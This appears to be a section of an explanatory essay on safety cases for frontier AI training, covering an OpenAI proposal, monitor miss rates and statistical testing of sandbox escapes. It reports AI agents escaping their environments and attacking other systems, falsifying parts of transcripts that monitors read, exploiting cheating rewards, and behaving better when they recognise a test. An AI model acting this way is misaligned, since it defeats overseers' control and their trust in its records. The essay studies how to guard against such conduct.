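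### Safety cases for AI

OpenAI proposed a stricter remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally safety cases like those for North Sea platforms, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given context", but OpenAI wants the argument made earlier because its agents did their damage during training and testing.

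The three parts of OpenAI's proposal cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines, under which developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, test the barriers around a model, keep records that agents cannot alter, and use a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects serious misbehaviour. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing a model.

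A developer can argue in several ways that a model is safe. The simplest argument is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Capability thresholds already rely on this argument, and the evidence for it comes from the tests used to check those thresholds.

The Hugging Face attack showed a weakness in testing models one at a time. METR found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that helped the others but risked failing their own task. A developer that wants to show that its models can't break into a company would therefore have to test large groups of them. The argument that models lack a dangerous ability also gets harder to make as they improve, and for hacking, it may no longer hold for the most capable ones.

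A developer can instead argue that its barriers would stop a capable model from doing harm even if it tried. This argument is closest to the safety case for a gas leak, and it needs evidence of how often each barrier fails. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, 1 in 1,000 escapes its sealed environment, and a monitor misses 1 escape in 10. The company should expect 20 escapes, two of them undetected, and the chance of at least one undetected escape is about 86%. If the monitor missed only 1 escape in 1,000, that chance would fall to about 2%.

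Those figures hold only if the agents fail independently, which they did not at OpenAI. Once one agent found something useful, it could post it for hundreds of others. The barriers may also share a weakness, as the platform's valves and sprays did. If an agent can alter the records that a monitor reads, for example, the escape and the failure to detect it have the same cause. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. A good safety case would have to settle that disagreement, since its argument depends on the monitor receiving accurate records.

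The remaining argument is that the model would not try to do harm, even if it could. A developer might support this argument by checking the training for rewards that encourage cheating, testing how the model behaves when it has a chance to break the rules, and examining its internal workings.

An Anthropic experiment provides good evidence that faulty training tasks can make a model dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Developers can check their own training tasks for similar flaws.

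Passing such a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic's ordinary models entered three organisations' systems even though the company had spent months removing bad training tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so OpenAI recommends that developers measure how often this happens and block a run if it happens too often.

The main objection to all these arguments is that industrial safety cases rest on stable designs and long records of failure. An oil company can look up how often a type of valve sticks and expect next year's valves to behave much the same. An AI model changes during training. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing increased during one of the training runs behind its prototype, so a test at the start would have understated the danger at the end. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it may be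 hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

Unlike oil companies, AI developers can repeat a test thousands of times. If 3,000 independent trials produce no escapes, a developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But at that rate, 20,000 agents would still produce 20 escapes. To be equally confident that the expected number of escapes was at most 0.1, the developer would need about 600,000 trials without an escape. It would then have to repeat many of them whenever the model changed substantially, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

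Developers could also pool their records, as a range safety officer did with the 2,900 rocket flights Feynman cited. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A shared log would have given Anthropic reason to check its contractors' networks before OpenAI's accident prompted it to, though the log would not give a reliable failure rate for a new model.

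Even a safety case without reliable probabilities could have been useful in June. OpenAI would have had to write down that the hacking test was safe because agents could not reach the internet or communicate with each other. The responders' findings on 27 June contradicted at least the second claim, so the case would no longer have supported running the test. The Nimrod safety case shows how easily such a document can go unread. OpenAI would therefore have needed to set a rule that the test stops when an assumption in the safety case fails, and to give the person on call the power to enforce it.
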